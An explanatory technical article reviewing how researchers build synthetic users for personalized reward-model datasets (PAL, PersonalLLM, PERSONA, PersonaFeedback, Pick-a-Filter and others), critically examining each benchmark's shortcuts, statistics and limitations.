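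Chen and colleagues used this version to compare PAL with the personalized form of DPO that Li, Lipton and Leqi proposed. PAL was 1.7 percentage points more accurate on seen users and 36 points more accurate on unseen users. Most of the gap on unseen users probably arose because PAL adjusted its weights using some of their labels, whereas personalized DPO treated them all as the same general user.

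With 20 labels from each unseen user, PAL did about as well on them as on seen users. Although 20 labels is few for a real person, it is more than this dataset requires, because one noise-free choice between a long and a short summary reveals a user's group. The rule also ignores the original annotators' judgments of the summaries, so the minority still prefers a short summary even when it leaves out the point of the post.

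Unequal groups are useful because a method can serve only the majority and still have high average accuracy. If 80% of users prefer long summaries, a single-reward model that always favours length is right 80% of the time but wrong about every choice the minority makes. A builder who knows which group each user belongs to can report accuracy for each group.

### Users made from statements

The text to start from need not contain preferences at all. Anthropic's Persona dataset describes many personalities, each with 500 statements that someone with that personality would agree with and 500 that they would not. Chen and colleagues turned these statements into users for PAL. Each user has one interest, and the groups come from this list:

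- Two groups: art and literature.
- Three groups: art, literature and mathematics.
- Four groups: the same three and music.
- Five groups: the same four and science.
- Six groups: the same five and sports.

The preprint describes a questionnaire in which each prompt is a statement and the two outputs to compare are "yes" and "no". A user answers yes to the statements listed as fitting their persona and no to all others. For example, a user interested in mathematics agrees with a statement about enjoying mathematics, while a user interested in art rejects it. Because the two outputs never change, Chen and colleagues used the version of PAL in which the user's point moves with the prompt. The project's web page describes a different format, in which users choose between two statements.

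The questionnaire's rule makes interests mutually exclusive. A user interested in art has to reject every statement about enjoying mathematics, although many people like both. Taken literally, the rule also makes this user reject a statement about disliking mathematics, because that isn't on the art list either, so a user's answers can be inconsistent with each other.

The rule also affects how much the groups conflict. If a statement fits only one of three personas, two of the three groups answer no, and a single-reward model that always predicts no is right two thirds of the time. With six groups, it is right five sixths of the time. Adding groups can therefore make the population more varied while raising the single-reward baseline's accuracy on these statements.

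Chen and colleagues created 10,000 users per group, and varied the number of true groups and the number of prototypes PAL could use. They repeated the experiments five times. In the main test, each seen user answered 1,000 questions. PAL's accuracy on seen users rose towards 100% as the number of prototypes approached the true number of groups. Varying the number of dimensions in PAL's space from 4 to 64 made little difference.

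They also varied the number of questions per seen user from 75 to 1,000. Accuracy improved with more answers and, according to the project's web page, levelled off at 100% once PAL had at least three prototypes, the true number of groups. The preprint gives the true number of groups in this test as four. In both accounts, PAL needs enough prototypes as well as enough answers. In a separate simulation with points in a geometric space, Chen and colleagues found that modelling several groups could reduce accuracy when each user gave too few labels.

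The 100% is less impressive than it seems, because the population answers the same questions so often. The three personas have 3,000 statements between them. If the questions are spread evenly, 10,000 users who answer 1,000 each give every statement more than 3,000 answers from each group. Unless the researchers held back the test statements from all users, PAL could predict a seen user's answer by identifying their group and using its earlier answers to the same statement, without using what the statement says about art or mathematics.

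For unseen users, Chen and colleagues learned the weights from between 1 and 1,000 answers. With one prototype there are no weights to learn, so extra answers made no difference. With two, accuracy improved quickly at first and then levelled off. With more prototypes, PAL needed more answers from each unseen user.

This agrees with a theoretical result on the project's page. With enough seen users, the part of the error bound that depends on the new user's labels is proportional to √(K/m), ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of prototypes and m is the number of labels from that user. Keeping this part of the bound the same with eight prototypes instead of two therefore takes about four times as many labels. A developer who doesn't know the true number of groups can use extra prototypes, but each new user may then have to answer more questions.

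## How can reward models stand in for users?

All the users in UltraFeedback-P depend on the judgments of one model, GPT-4. A dataset builder can get a wider range of preferences from single-reward models that other developers have published. Two of these models will usually rank a good answer above a bad one, but they may rank two good answers differently. Each model can therefore stand in for one user, and a weighted mix of several models can stand in for another.

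### Ten models, many users

*PersonalLLM* is a public dataset from Columbia University that uses such mixes. The researchers gathered 37,919 prompts from existing collections, dropped those longer than 2,400 characters, and drew 10,402 of the rest at random, 9,402 for training and 1,000 for testing. Eight language models answered every prompt: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Command R+, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. All were strong models at the time, so their responses to a prompt should differ more in style and content than in quality.

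Ten public reward models then scored every response, which makes 832,160 scores. A synthetic user is a list of ten weights, w₁ to w₁₀, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The user's score for response y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = w₁·RM₁(x, y) + w₂·RM₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀·RM₁₀(x, y),

where RM₁ to RM₁₀ are the ten reward models. The user always prefers the response with the higher score. Since the dataset includes the ten scores, creating another user takes only arithmetic.

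A mix can have a favourite that none of its models would choose. The table shows this with two reward models and invented scores.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | User with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | User with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | User with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | **4.6** | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | **4.0** | 4.0 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.0 | **4.6** |

However, equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If Model 2 ranked the responses in the same order but gave scores ten times as large, the user in the middle would prefer C, just as Model 2 does. Reward models from different developers can differ in scale like this, and the formula adds their scores without rescaling them.

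### What the concentration parameter does

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares that add up to 1. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how even the shares are. Each weight averages 0.1 for any α, but a small α gives most users one large weight and nine tiny ones.

The sum of a user's squared weights measures how concentrated they are. It is 1 for a user who puts all the weight on one model, 0.5 for one who splits it equally between two, and 0.1 for one who splits it equally among all ten. Each weight has a variance of 0.09 / (10α + 1). Adding the squared mean, 0.01, and multiplying by ten gives the expected sum, (α + 1) / (10α + 1).

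| α | Expected sum of squared weights | What the users are like |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | Nearly identical, all close to the average of the ten models |
| 1 | 0.18 | Varied mixes of several models |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | Mostly one or two models |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Usually one main model with some influence from others |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | Close to a single model |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | Copies of a single model, with rare exceptions |

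A single-reward model could serve everyone at the top of the table, but by the bottom the population has become ten preference groups, however many users the builder draws. Two random users there follow the same reward model about one time in ten. The *PersonalLLM* preprint describes users clustering very tightly around the ten models at α = 0.01, and its main experiments use α = 0.05.

### Do these users vary as people do?

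To measure variety, the researchers had 1,000 simulated users choose their favourite among the eight responses to each test prompt. They compared these users with a baseline of 1,000 personas, made by adding descriptions of invented people to the input of one reward model. The most popular response won a majority of the weighted users on about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% for the personas. At least five different responses were somebody's favourite on roughly 60% of prompts for the weighted users and 30% for the personas.

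The baseline is weak because it uses a single reward model, which may largely ignore the added description, while the weighted users draw on ten. Variety is also easy to produce without any real preferences, since ten models choosing favourites at random would pick at least five different responses on about 94% of prompts.

Other results suggest that the variety isn't just noise. Users disagreed more on prompts containing words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where", a pattern that random choices would not produce. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each user's best and worst responses and found that most users liked educational content and disliked very formal writing, to varying degrees, but shared no preference for long answers or bullet points.

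The researchers compared the simulated population with real people using OpinionQA, a set of survey questions that a large sample of Americans had answered. They computed a representativeness score, which is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human answers. This distance measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match the other. The simulated population scored 0.839 against the US population as a whole, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. It also came closest to 59 of 60 demographic groups. The exception was people who had not finished high school, for whom ada, an early OpenAI model, scored 0.835 and the simulated population scored 0.832.

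Ada's results are a reason for caution, since this small model beat the much more capable text-davinci-003 on every group, usually by about 0.1. The score probably favours any respondent whose answers are spread out, because people's answers to survey questions are spread out too. It also compares only the totals for each question, so it would stay the same if someone shuffled the answers to each question among the simulated users, leaving no user with a coherent set of opinions.

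### Personalizing a chatbot for weighted users

The main experiments in *PersonalLLM* test a chatbot's responses and do not train a personalized reward model. The chatbot, Llama 3 8B, wrote a response for each of 1,000 new users, and that user's weighted formula scored it. The chatbot learned about each user only from examples in its prompt, a technique called in-context learning.

In the first experiment, the examples came from the same user's choices on up to five similar prompts. The chatbot did best when it saw only the responses that the user liked most. Adding the least-liked responses for contrast made it do worse. But even a least-liked response falsely labeled as liked was better than no example. All eight models that wrote the examples are stronger than Llama 3 8B, so the chatbot could improve by imitating them without learning anything about the user. Still, least-liked responses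 helped more when the prompt correctly described them as disliked.

The second experiment gave each new user a history of five random prompts, which might be unrelated to the new question. It also simulated 10,000 earlier users with 50 labelled prompts each. A program found the 20 earlier users whose choices most resembled the new user's, then took three relevant examples from their histories. The best measure of resemblance used both liked and disliked responses. With that measure, the borrowed examples worked slightly better than the new user's own history.

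### When every user copies one model

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) used the same scores to study whether personalized reward models fail people with unusual preferences. They set α to 0.001 to strengthen the disagreement and drew 100 users, each with 20 training pairs and 20 test pairs. Each pair contains the user's favourite and least favourite of the eight responses.

Each user's support rate is how often the other 99 users would make the same choices on that user's pairs. The 15 users with the lowest support rates became the minority. PAFO first trains a reward model on all users, then trains a copy of it further on the minority. For each training user, a final model learns to reproduce the score gaps of whichever of these two models fits that user's group. The final model doesn't need group labels at test time.

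The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each method predicted correctly. P-RLHF learns a vector for each user, and the reweighted version gives the minority's pairs more influence during training. GPO (group preference optimization) predicts a user's choices from examples of their earlier choices.

| Method | All users | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-reward model | 83.2 | 87.9 | 56.7 |
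| VPL | 81.3 | 86.7 | 50.3 |
| GPO | 80.6 | 88.8 | 34.0 |
| P-RLHF | 86.5 | 89.3 | 70.3 |
| P-RLHF, reweighted | 87.6 | 90.1 | 73.3 |
| PAFO | 88.7 | 91.1 | 75.0 |

PAFO did best for both groups. But the minority has only 300 test pairs, and PAFO's lead over simple reweighting there is five pairs, which could easily be chance. Its lead over ordinary P-RLHF is 14 pairs.

With 100 users and ten models, the Dirichlet distribution makes about ten users copy each model. The "minority", meaning the 15 least supported users, are therefore probably copies of the one or two reward models that agree least with the others. A method that does well on these users has learned one or two unusual scoring functions, and it can combine the training pairs of all the users who share each one.

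One of the ten models, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, is, judging by its name, a cost model, which normally gives higher numbers to more harmful responses. Unless the builder reverses the sign, a user who copies this model prefers harmful responses. GPO's 34% would fit a minority of such users, because a score so far below 50% means that they usually chose the response GPO ranked lower. This explanation is only a guess, since an ordinary reward model with odd preferences could have the same effect.

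A small α does not guarantee much conflict, as the single-reward model's score of 83.2% shows. Almost every user follows just one of the reward models, but these models mostly give their highest and lowest scores to the same responses. A dataset builder who wants more conflict has to select the response pairs as well as the weights.

### Predicting a model that was left out

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) used no weights. Eight public reward models, each acting as one user, labelled the pairs in UltraFeedback, and the researchers kept only the pairs that split the models 5–3 or 4–4. They ran eight rounds, each time training on seven of the models and testing on the remaining one. A second version used the ten models from *PersonalLLM*, with the first two responses to each prompt as the pair.

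Their method, the reward-feature model (RFM), learns numerical features of responses and, for each training user, a weight on every feature. A user's score for a response is the weighted sum of its features. For an unseen user, RFM keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, here from 50 labelled pairs. In most cases, RFM matched or significantly beat both a single-reward model and a "linear baseline", which fits the new user's weights in the same way but on features learned from everyone's pooled labels.

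The filter makes the single-reward model easy to beat. Even if it learned the majority preference of the seven training models perfectly, on a 5–3 pair it would be right for the five and wrong for the three. On a 4–4 pair, it would be wrong for all eight, because leaving out any model gives the other side a 4–3 majority. Its average accuracy over the eight rounds could not exceed 62.5%, and would fall below 50% if more than a fifth of the pairs split evenly. The linear baseline is a better comparison because it also learns from the new user's 50 pairs. RFM's advantage over it suggests that keeping track of which model gave each label during training produces more useful features.

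The paper's theory shows why it matters that there are only seven training users. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. The bound shrinks to zero as the number of users grows, but if that number is fixed, it stays above zero even with unlimited labels from each user. Drawing thousands of users from ten reward models at a very small α doesn't help much, because nearly all of them are copies of other users.

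### Does the dataset favour certain methods?

RFM's formula for a user is the same as *PersonalLLM*'s, with learned features in place of the ten reward models. If RFM learned features equivalent to the ten scores, ten weights would describe every user in the dataset exactly. Barreto and colleagues point out that PReF, another recent method, has the same structure. So does LoRe, which also requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, as Dirichlet weights do. A high score on *PersonalLLM* for any of these three methods could therefore mean only that the method shares the dataset's assumption, an advantage VPL does not have.

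In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues simulated users who like or dislike each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, and judge the response by adding up these preferences. With ten labelled pairs from each unseen user, RFM predicted 70.5% of choices correctly, against 62.6% for a single-reward model and 62.9% for the linear baseline. A more flexible, non-linear method got 55.4%, which the researchers think is because it had too many parameters to learn from ten pairs. Having fewer parameters to learn is a real advantage of simple methods, but these users' preferences were weighted sums, so there were no non-linear patterns for the flexible method to capture.

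The assumption is weaker than it looks, though, because RFM's features can be any function of the prompt and the response. With one feature per training user, it could represent all of them, however complicated their tastes. RFM does assume that a new user's scores are a weighted sum of the features it learned from earlier users. *PersonalLLM* guarantees this as long as the training users cover all ten models, but the test on left-out reward models doesn't guarantee it, because nobody built the eighth model as a mix of the other seven. RFM's results on that test are therefore better evidence for the assumption than any score on Dirichlet users.

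Reward models may also disagree because of chance differences in training. One sample prompt in *PersonalLLM* asks for five words that rhyme with "cat". The eight responses are almost identical lists of words like "bat", "hat" and "mat", yet every user still has a favourite and a least favourite. *PersonalLLM* also reports that many reward models give different scores when the batch size changes, so the researchers scored each response separately. This makes the labels reproducible, but when two responses score almost the same, the user's choice may still depend on a technical detail.

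Six of the ten reward models come from two developers. One of these developers supplied RM-Gemma-2B, RM-Gemma-7B and RM-Mistral-7B, whose names differ only in the language model they started from. If all three learned from the same human choices, their disagreements come from the starting models and the training process, not from differences between people. A dataset builder could estimate this effect by training one reward model twice on the same labels, with different random starting values, and counting how often the two versions disagree.

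*PersonalLLM* doesn't claim that its simulated users behave like people, and it lists realism among the dataset's limitations. It compares the dataset to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which programs are tested on distinguishing 120 breeds of dog. Few people need a program that can do this, but methods that improved on ImageNet also improved on practical tasks. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a program that recognises ImageNet's photographs has learned something about real dogs, while a method that predicts a mix of reward models may have learned only about reward models.

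Barreto and colleagues go further, arguing that each of their reward models reflects the opinions of a group of real people because it learned from human choices. Training on pooled labels probably smoothed out some of the differences within each group, and they expect RFM's advantage to be larger with individual people. They may be right if a modest number of shared features can describe people's tastes. But individuals are also less consistent than a reward model, and noise in a new user's 50 labels would make that user's weights harder to fit.

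## How are language models made to act as users?

The reward models that serve as users in *PersonalLLM* have preferences that nobody chose and that are hard to describe. A builder who wants a particular kind of user, such as a retired nurse who distrusts politicians, needs a model that can follow a written description. Builders use language models in two ways. In the first, the model reads a persona and chooses between two responses as that person would. In the second, the model writes two responses so that only one suits the user, and the builder labels that one as preferred without using a judge.

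### Choosing in character

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Perspective in *Drift*. They took personas from an earlier collection, matched questions and answers to each one, and used GPT-4 as a judge to label the answers from the persona's point of view. Such labels are cheap, so Perspective averages 7,645 examples per persona, compared with 19.5 per person in PRISM.

Kim and colleagues' method, also called Drift, learns a user's tastes from only 50 to 100 examples. The remaining labels help to evaluate it. Because Drift changes what a chatbot writes, the new answers have no labels. The researchers could train reference reward models to score these answers because they had thousands of labels per persona; twenty labels from a real person would not be enough.

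Drift describes a user by weights on attributes such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical". To measure how emotional an answer is, a small language model computes the answer's probability twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that describes an emotional assistant. For question x and answer y, the attribute's score is

log P(y | x, emotional prompt) − log P(y | x, plain prompt).

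The user's reward is a weighted sum of these scores. Drift fits weights for 41 attributes and steers the chatbot with the seven whose weights have the largest absolute values. The users in *PersonalLLM* also follow a weighted sum, because the dataset's builder defined them that way. GPT-4 need not follow one when it chooses on behalf of a persona, so success on Perspective is somewhat better evidence than success on *PersonalLLM* that weighted sums can describe varied tastes.

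Each reference model imitates GPT-4 playing a persona, so a chatbot can score well by exploiting a mistake by either model.

The builder also has to decide which questions each persona asks. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) uses 50 personas spread over 11 axes of disagreement. Each persona has 100 training pairs and 100 test pairs, half on questions specific to that persona and half on questions meant to divide the personas. Persona-specific questions make the data more like real use, since a farmer and a student ask a chatbot about different things. These questions also let a reward model infer the persona from the topic and apply what it learned about that persona in training, without using any context pairs.

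### Personas from census records

To avoid this shortcut, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, drew personas and questions independently of each other. Any persona can therefore get any question. They built the personas in four steps:

1. A program samples attributes from the individual records of the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau. Ordinary census tables mostly give totals for one attribute at a time and show little about which attributes occur together.
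2. GPT-4 checks each profile for contradictions, and the program replaces those that fail, about 8.5% of them.
3. The program adds a personality profile, using published probabilities for the "Big Five" traits, and picks core values, quirks and mannerisms from a hand-made list.
4. GPT-4 fills in open-ended details under headings such as lifestyle.

Castricato and colleagues produced 1,586 personas and took the questions from PRISM. They dropped any question that had no question mark or fewer than five words, then used GPT-4 to remove those unlikely to divide opinion. This left 3,868 of the 8,011 questions.

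The labels combine the two designs. GPT-4 first answered the question without seeing the persona, then read the persona and rewrote its answer to reflect that person's values. Castricato and colleagues assumed that the persona would always prefer the rewrite. When GPT-4 played the persona and judged the two answers, it chose the rewrite 96% of the time. The researchers used rewrites because developers have already trained the strongest chatbots on human feedback, so several ordinary answers from one chatbot may be too similar for personas to disagree about.

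Each persona has 200 pairs, for a total of 317,200. Half are for training. The other half is for testing and is split equally between questions from the training pool and questions the builders held back.

Rewriting creates a different shortcut, because each pair contains a generic answer and one rewritten for a persona, and the rewritten answer is always labelled as preferred. A single-reward model that learned to recognise rewritten answers could therefore predict every label without any information about the user. No pair has conflicting labels either, because GPT-4 writes each rewrite for one persona and no other persona labels it. However, each training question went to about 79 personas on average, so a dataset builder could create conflicts by pairing two personas' rewrites for the same question and labelling the pair in opposite ways for the two.

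Castricato and colleagues checked GPT-4's role-playing against 80 people. They selected 20 personas and assigned four participants to each, who answered ten questions as they thought the persona would. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

GPT-4 mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.8, which means it agreed with the participants on 80% to 90% of the questions if both answers are equally common. Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with them even more.

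The participants were also imitating the personas, so the check shows that people and language models interpret a description in much the same way. This matters if the persona is supposed to determine the label. The check does not show whether someone who fits the description would make the same choices.

Castricato and colleagues ran a second test to find out which attributes matter. They made 40 short personas with three attributes each, added a fourth attribute to a copy of each, and measured how often the two versions agreed. They repeated this for every attribute and found that no single one had a dominant effect.

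They also used the personas to test chatbots. A chatbot that did not see the persona wrote a suitably personalized answer only about 5% of the time. Chatbots did best when they saw the persona and first summarized the parts relevant to the question. These summaries most often left out age and lifestyle, so much of a long persona may be irrelevant to a given choice.

It is harder to establish whether real survey data make better synthetic users. In a test limited to India, data from *PLURAL* (2026), which starts from survey responses, worked better than data generated from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented people. But PersonaHub's roughly 1,300 India-related personas yielded only about 5,500 preference rows, far fewer than *PLURAL* has, so dataset size may explain part of the difference.

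### Responses written to differ

A dataset builder who has responses written to a specification doesn't need personas. The simplest way is to ask a language model for one response that has a given property and one that doesn't. Kim (2026) did this for two stylistic properties in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*. Federated learning trains a shared model while each user's data stay on that user's device, and the users are called clients.

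Kim took 52,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which personalizes language models by merging the parameters of separately trained ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote an elementary and a PhD-level response to each prompt in one half, and a humorous and a serious response to each prompt in the other. The 40 simulated clients form four groups of ten, one for each combination of preferences, and each client has 650 response pairs of each kind.

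On both axes, half the clients want one response and half want the other, so a single-reward model should be right about 50% of the time on average. Kim's model averaged about that, but it was right more than 60% of the time for the two groups that like humour and less than 40% of the time for the other two, which suggests that it had learned to favour jokes.

The experiment compared two starting points for personalization: a single model trained on all clients' data, and four models, with the server assigning each client to the one that fit best. The assignments matched the four true groups exactly, but after about ten further training steps on each client's own labels, the single model predicted those clients' choices better than the four models did. It had probably learned to recognise humour and reading level from everyone's data, so each client's labels only had to set the direction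 of the preference, which takes few labels when there are two clear styles. The single model was also the better starting point on the Reddit TL;DR labels of 34 real annotators, whose preferences are less clear-cut.

This recipe needs no judge, but its labels are correct only if the model that wrote the answers followed its instructions. GPT-4o-mini may have failed to write a PhD-level answer to a trivial question, in which case the label for a client who "prefers" that answer would be arbitrary.

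*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed styles with criteria for each user. Its questions come from LaMP-QA, which also provides each asker's earlier questions and a rubric of about five points that a good answer should cover for that person. Gemini 3 Flash used the rubric to generate a chosen response and a rejected response written to avoid the rubric's points. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs, one per user, in three subject areas.

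Five annotators rated all the responses from 1 to 5. Gemini rewrote the ones the annotators criticized until a final human checker accepted them all. On the personal rubric, the chosen responses average between 4.84 and 4.93 in the three areas, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. The responses are much closer in general quality. For helpfulness, the chosen responses average at least 4.89, and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55. This gap is expected, because a response that avoids what the asker wanted to know is usually less helpful.

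The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model preferred the chosen response. Only the model in the last row had access to the rubric, and none of the other models had access to the user's history.

| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| InternLM2 7B, a single-reward model | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
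| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| VPL | 58.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| PAL | 48.8 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the rubric | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.6 |

A model with no information about a user would score 50% if the two responses differed only in how well they suited that user. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher scores to overlap between personal rubrics and common sense. One user's rubric, for example, includes talking to a supervisor, which is sound advice for almost anyone with a problem at work.

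Writing style could also reveal which response was chosen. A simple classifier given only the frequency of words like "the" and "of" in each response distinguished chosen from rejected responses with 61% to 65% accuracy. Unlike the reward models, however, this classifier was trained on other pairs from the benchmark. When Ma and colleagues had another model paraphrase every response, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most about two percentage points, so these models probably rely on content.

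Adding a user's raw history to the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the history into a predicted rubric, accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no history.

The low scores of VPL and PAL are weak evidence of how well the original methods work. The benchmark has only one question per user and therefore no context pairs, so Ma and colleagues had to train both methods on other data and adapt them. For instance, they replaced PAL's learned weights for each user with a network that predicts the weights from text.

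Ma and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark can identify the reward models most useful in practice. In the first test, a small chatbot wrote 16 answers to each question, a reward model picked the best one, and a language model judged that answer against the user's rubric. In the second, each reward model trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning. The benchmark's ranking of the reward models correlated at 0.26 with the results of the first test and 0.37 with those of the second, where 1 means the same order. The best correlations for two earlier benchmarks were 0.09 and 0.14.

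The ranking covers only six reward models, though, and with so few, a correlation has to be close to 0.9 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. One of them, a small InternLM2 model, was the worst on the benchmark in every subject area but came second in both practical tests. Ma and colleagues point out that each model's accuracy is based on hundreds of pairs per area. This makes the individual scores precise, but the correlation is still calculated from six models.

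### People judging for invented users

Language models can write everything in a dataset except the labels. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) expanded 20 real user profiles into 1,700 personas and used 200 of them for a benchmark. A language model answered questions for each persona in three ways: with the relevant parts of the profile, with 80% of the profile hidden, and with no profile. Nine people then chose the answer that best fit the persona and was most helpful.

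For harder cases, four language models rewrote the answers into versions of similar quality that differed slightly in how personal and how helpful they were. The nine people compared random pairs of these versions. Tao and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for larger groups of raters, and used it to sort the pairs:

- Easy: the answer people chose against one that is generic or does not fit the persona.
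- Medium: two similar versions, with a kappa above 0.6.
- Hard: two similar versions, with a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6.

After pairs with lower agreement were discarded, 8,298 cases remained. When GPT-4.1 judged answers to questions written for a specific persona, it matched the people's choice on 90.6% of easy cases, 76.5% of medium cases and 69.1% of hard cases. Models trained for long reasoning did no better. So a language model can usually tell a personalized answer from a generic one, which is the comparison in *PERSONA*, but it is much less reliable when both answers are personalized.

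Tao and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 pairs in which an answer written for a persona was always preferred to one written without the persona. After training, the models matched the human labels more often. Some of that gain was to be expected, because the easy cases involve nearly the same comparison as the training pairs.

### When the persona does not settle the choice

All of these human labels come from people guessing what someone else would want. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) instead tested language models against the choices of the real people the personas describe. Each model read a person's profile and predicted which of two options that person had chosen. GPT-4 was the most accurate overall, averaging 72.5% across four datasets, compared with 50% for random guessing.

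GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the dataset. It was right 94.6% of the time on Reddit posts in which one option openly reflects the profile, a task that mostly requires matching two pieces of text. It was right on 72.8% of choices in PRISM, 63.5% in OpinionQA's opinion surveys, and 59.1% in a dataset of reactions to distressing news stories.

Dong and colleagues blame much of this on "persona sparsity", meaning that the profile lacks the facts that would decide the choice. Knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't tell you what they like to drink. A better judge could not fully solve this problem. When groups of three people predicted 300 of the survey answers from the same profiles, their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4.

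A synthetic user has no real preference to check the judge's label against. If the persona is a doctor and the question is about drinks, GPT-4 still has to pick an answer, and its pick counts as the persona's true preference. The label may depend on the wording of the prompt or on GPT-4's own biases, and several personas may share the same arbitrary preference.

A judge without a useful persona can also fall back on general quality. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4 less and less information about each user. The table shows its overall accuracy, calculated from their counts of correct answers.

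| What GPT-4 knew about the user | PRISM | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 72.7% | 63.4% |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| Religion only | 72.7% | 58.8% |

The full profile helped on OpinionQA, but on PRISM, GPT-4 did just as well with the user's religion alone. Dong and colleagues suggest that many PRISM pairs contain one clearly better response, which most people would prefer. Someone who saw only the 72.7% might conclude that GPT-4 was good at playing these users. A builder can guard against this mistake by running the judge again without the persona, or with somebody else's, to check how much the labels depend on the persona.

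Asking the judge to rate its certainty also helps. When GPT-4 rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, it was right on 90.8% of PRISM choices and 80.4% of survey answers. But it was this certain about only 12% of the PRISM choices and 16% of the survey answers. Keeping only those cases would make a dataset's labels more trustworthy but its population less realistic, because people's profiles would nearly always explain what they want. Weaker models judged their certainty poorly, and models rarely declared a tie when they had the option.

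Language models can also fill the gaps with stereotypes, even before any judge sees the persona. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) generated more than 740,000 personas to vary the writing style of simulated chatbot users. At first, the language models often made Swiss personas watchmakers or software engineers, and disproportionately gave farming jobs to people from Eastern Europe and Asia. Drawing occupations independently of region fixed this but also removed real differences between regional economies, which the census records behind *PERSONA* keep.

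Neither approach stops a judge from relying on stereotypes when it labels the pairs. A judge given only a persona's age and job may assign the same taste to every persona who shares them. Disagreements between personas then follow demographic lines, so a personalized reward model can predict their labels more easily than it could predict the choices of real people, who vary within every group.

### What a plausibility check can prove

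Builders often ask people whether the generated preferences look reasonable. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, for an assistant that offers help without being asked. They sampled 1,000 personas from a collection based on US census statistics, and GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each one. At various points in the week, the assistant offered help, and the simulated user said whether the offer was welcome and how the assistant should have made it. For example, a user might prefer to hear about deliveries only after six on weekdays.

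Five raters reviewed 600 of the roughly 100,000 examples. All five rated the same 100, and the other 500 got one rating each, for 1,000 ratings in total. The raters marked 67.4% as usable for training, 24.9% as borderline and 7.7% as unusable. On five-point scales, relevance to the activity averaged 4.07, realism 4.00, and the fit between preference and persona 3.88.

These ratings can expose preferences that are incoherent or contradict the persona, but they can't show that the persona led to one preference rather than another. A rater might find it equally reasonable for an accountant to want delivery notices after six or at lunch. A stricter test would ask raters which of two personas a preference belongs to. Even a correct match would be limited evidence about real users, since people in Dong and colleagues' experiment predicted only 63% of the answers from real profiles. Xuan and colleagues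 claim only plausibility.

Reviewing examples one at a time can also miss errors in the population as a whole, because each example may look plausible on its own. Xuan and colleagues compared the generated schedules with the American Time Use Survey, after weighting its respondents to match the personas. Work and productivity made up 24% of the generated activities, against 6.5% in the survey, while travel made up 8%, against 17.4%.

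## How are conflicting preferences over images simulated?

Chen and colleagues added disagreement to Pick-a-Pic by changing the colours of images without changing what they depict. They had found very little disagreement in the original dataset. More than one user labelled 12,487 of the image pairs in its training set, and these users disagreed on only 701 (5.6%). In the validation and test sets, 2,714 pairs had labels from different users, who never disagreed. A rate of 5.6% would have produced about 150 disagreements, so those pairs may have been easier to judge or selected differently.

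### Warm and cool tones

The altered dataset, Pick-a-Filter, has one preference group that likes cool tones and one that likes warm tones. Chen and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They removed ties and kept the 234 users who had more than 50 labels and appeared in both the training and test sets.
2. They sorted these users by their number of labels and divided them into two groups of 117, ignoring their real tastes in colour.
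3. They selected a random share β of each user's pairs to alter, and left the rest unchanged. They call β the mixture ratio.
4. In half of the selected pairs, they tinted only the preferred image, in the colour the group likes. In the other half, they tinted only the rejected image, in the colour the group dislikes.

Suppose a real user asked for a lighthouse in a storm and preferred image A to image B. The table shows what this pair becomes for each user group.

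| User's group | If the preferred image gets the tint | If the rejected image gets the tint | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool tones | A is blue, B is unchanged | A is unchanged, B is red | A |
| Warm tones | A is red, B is unchanged | A is unchanged, B is blue | A |

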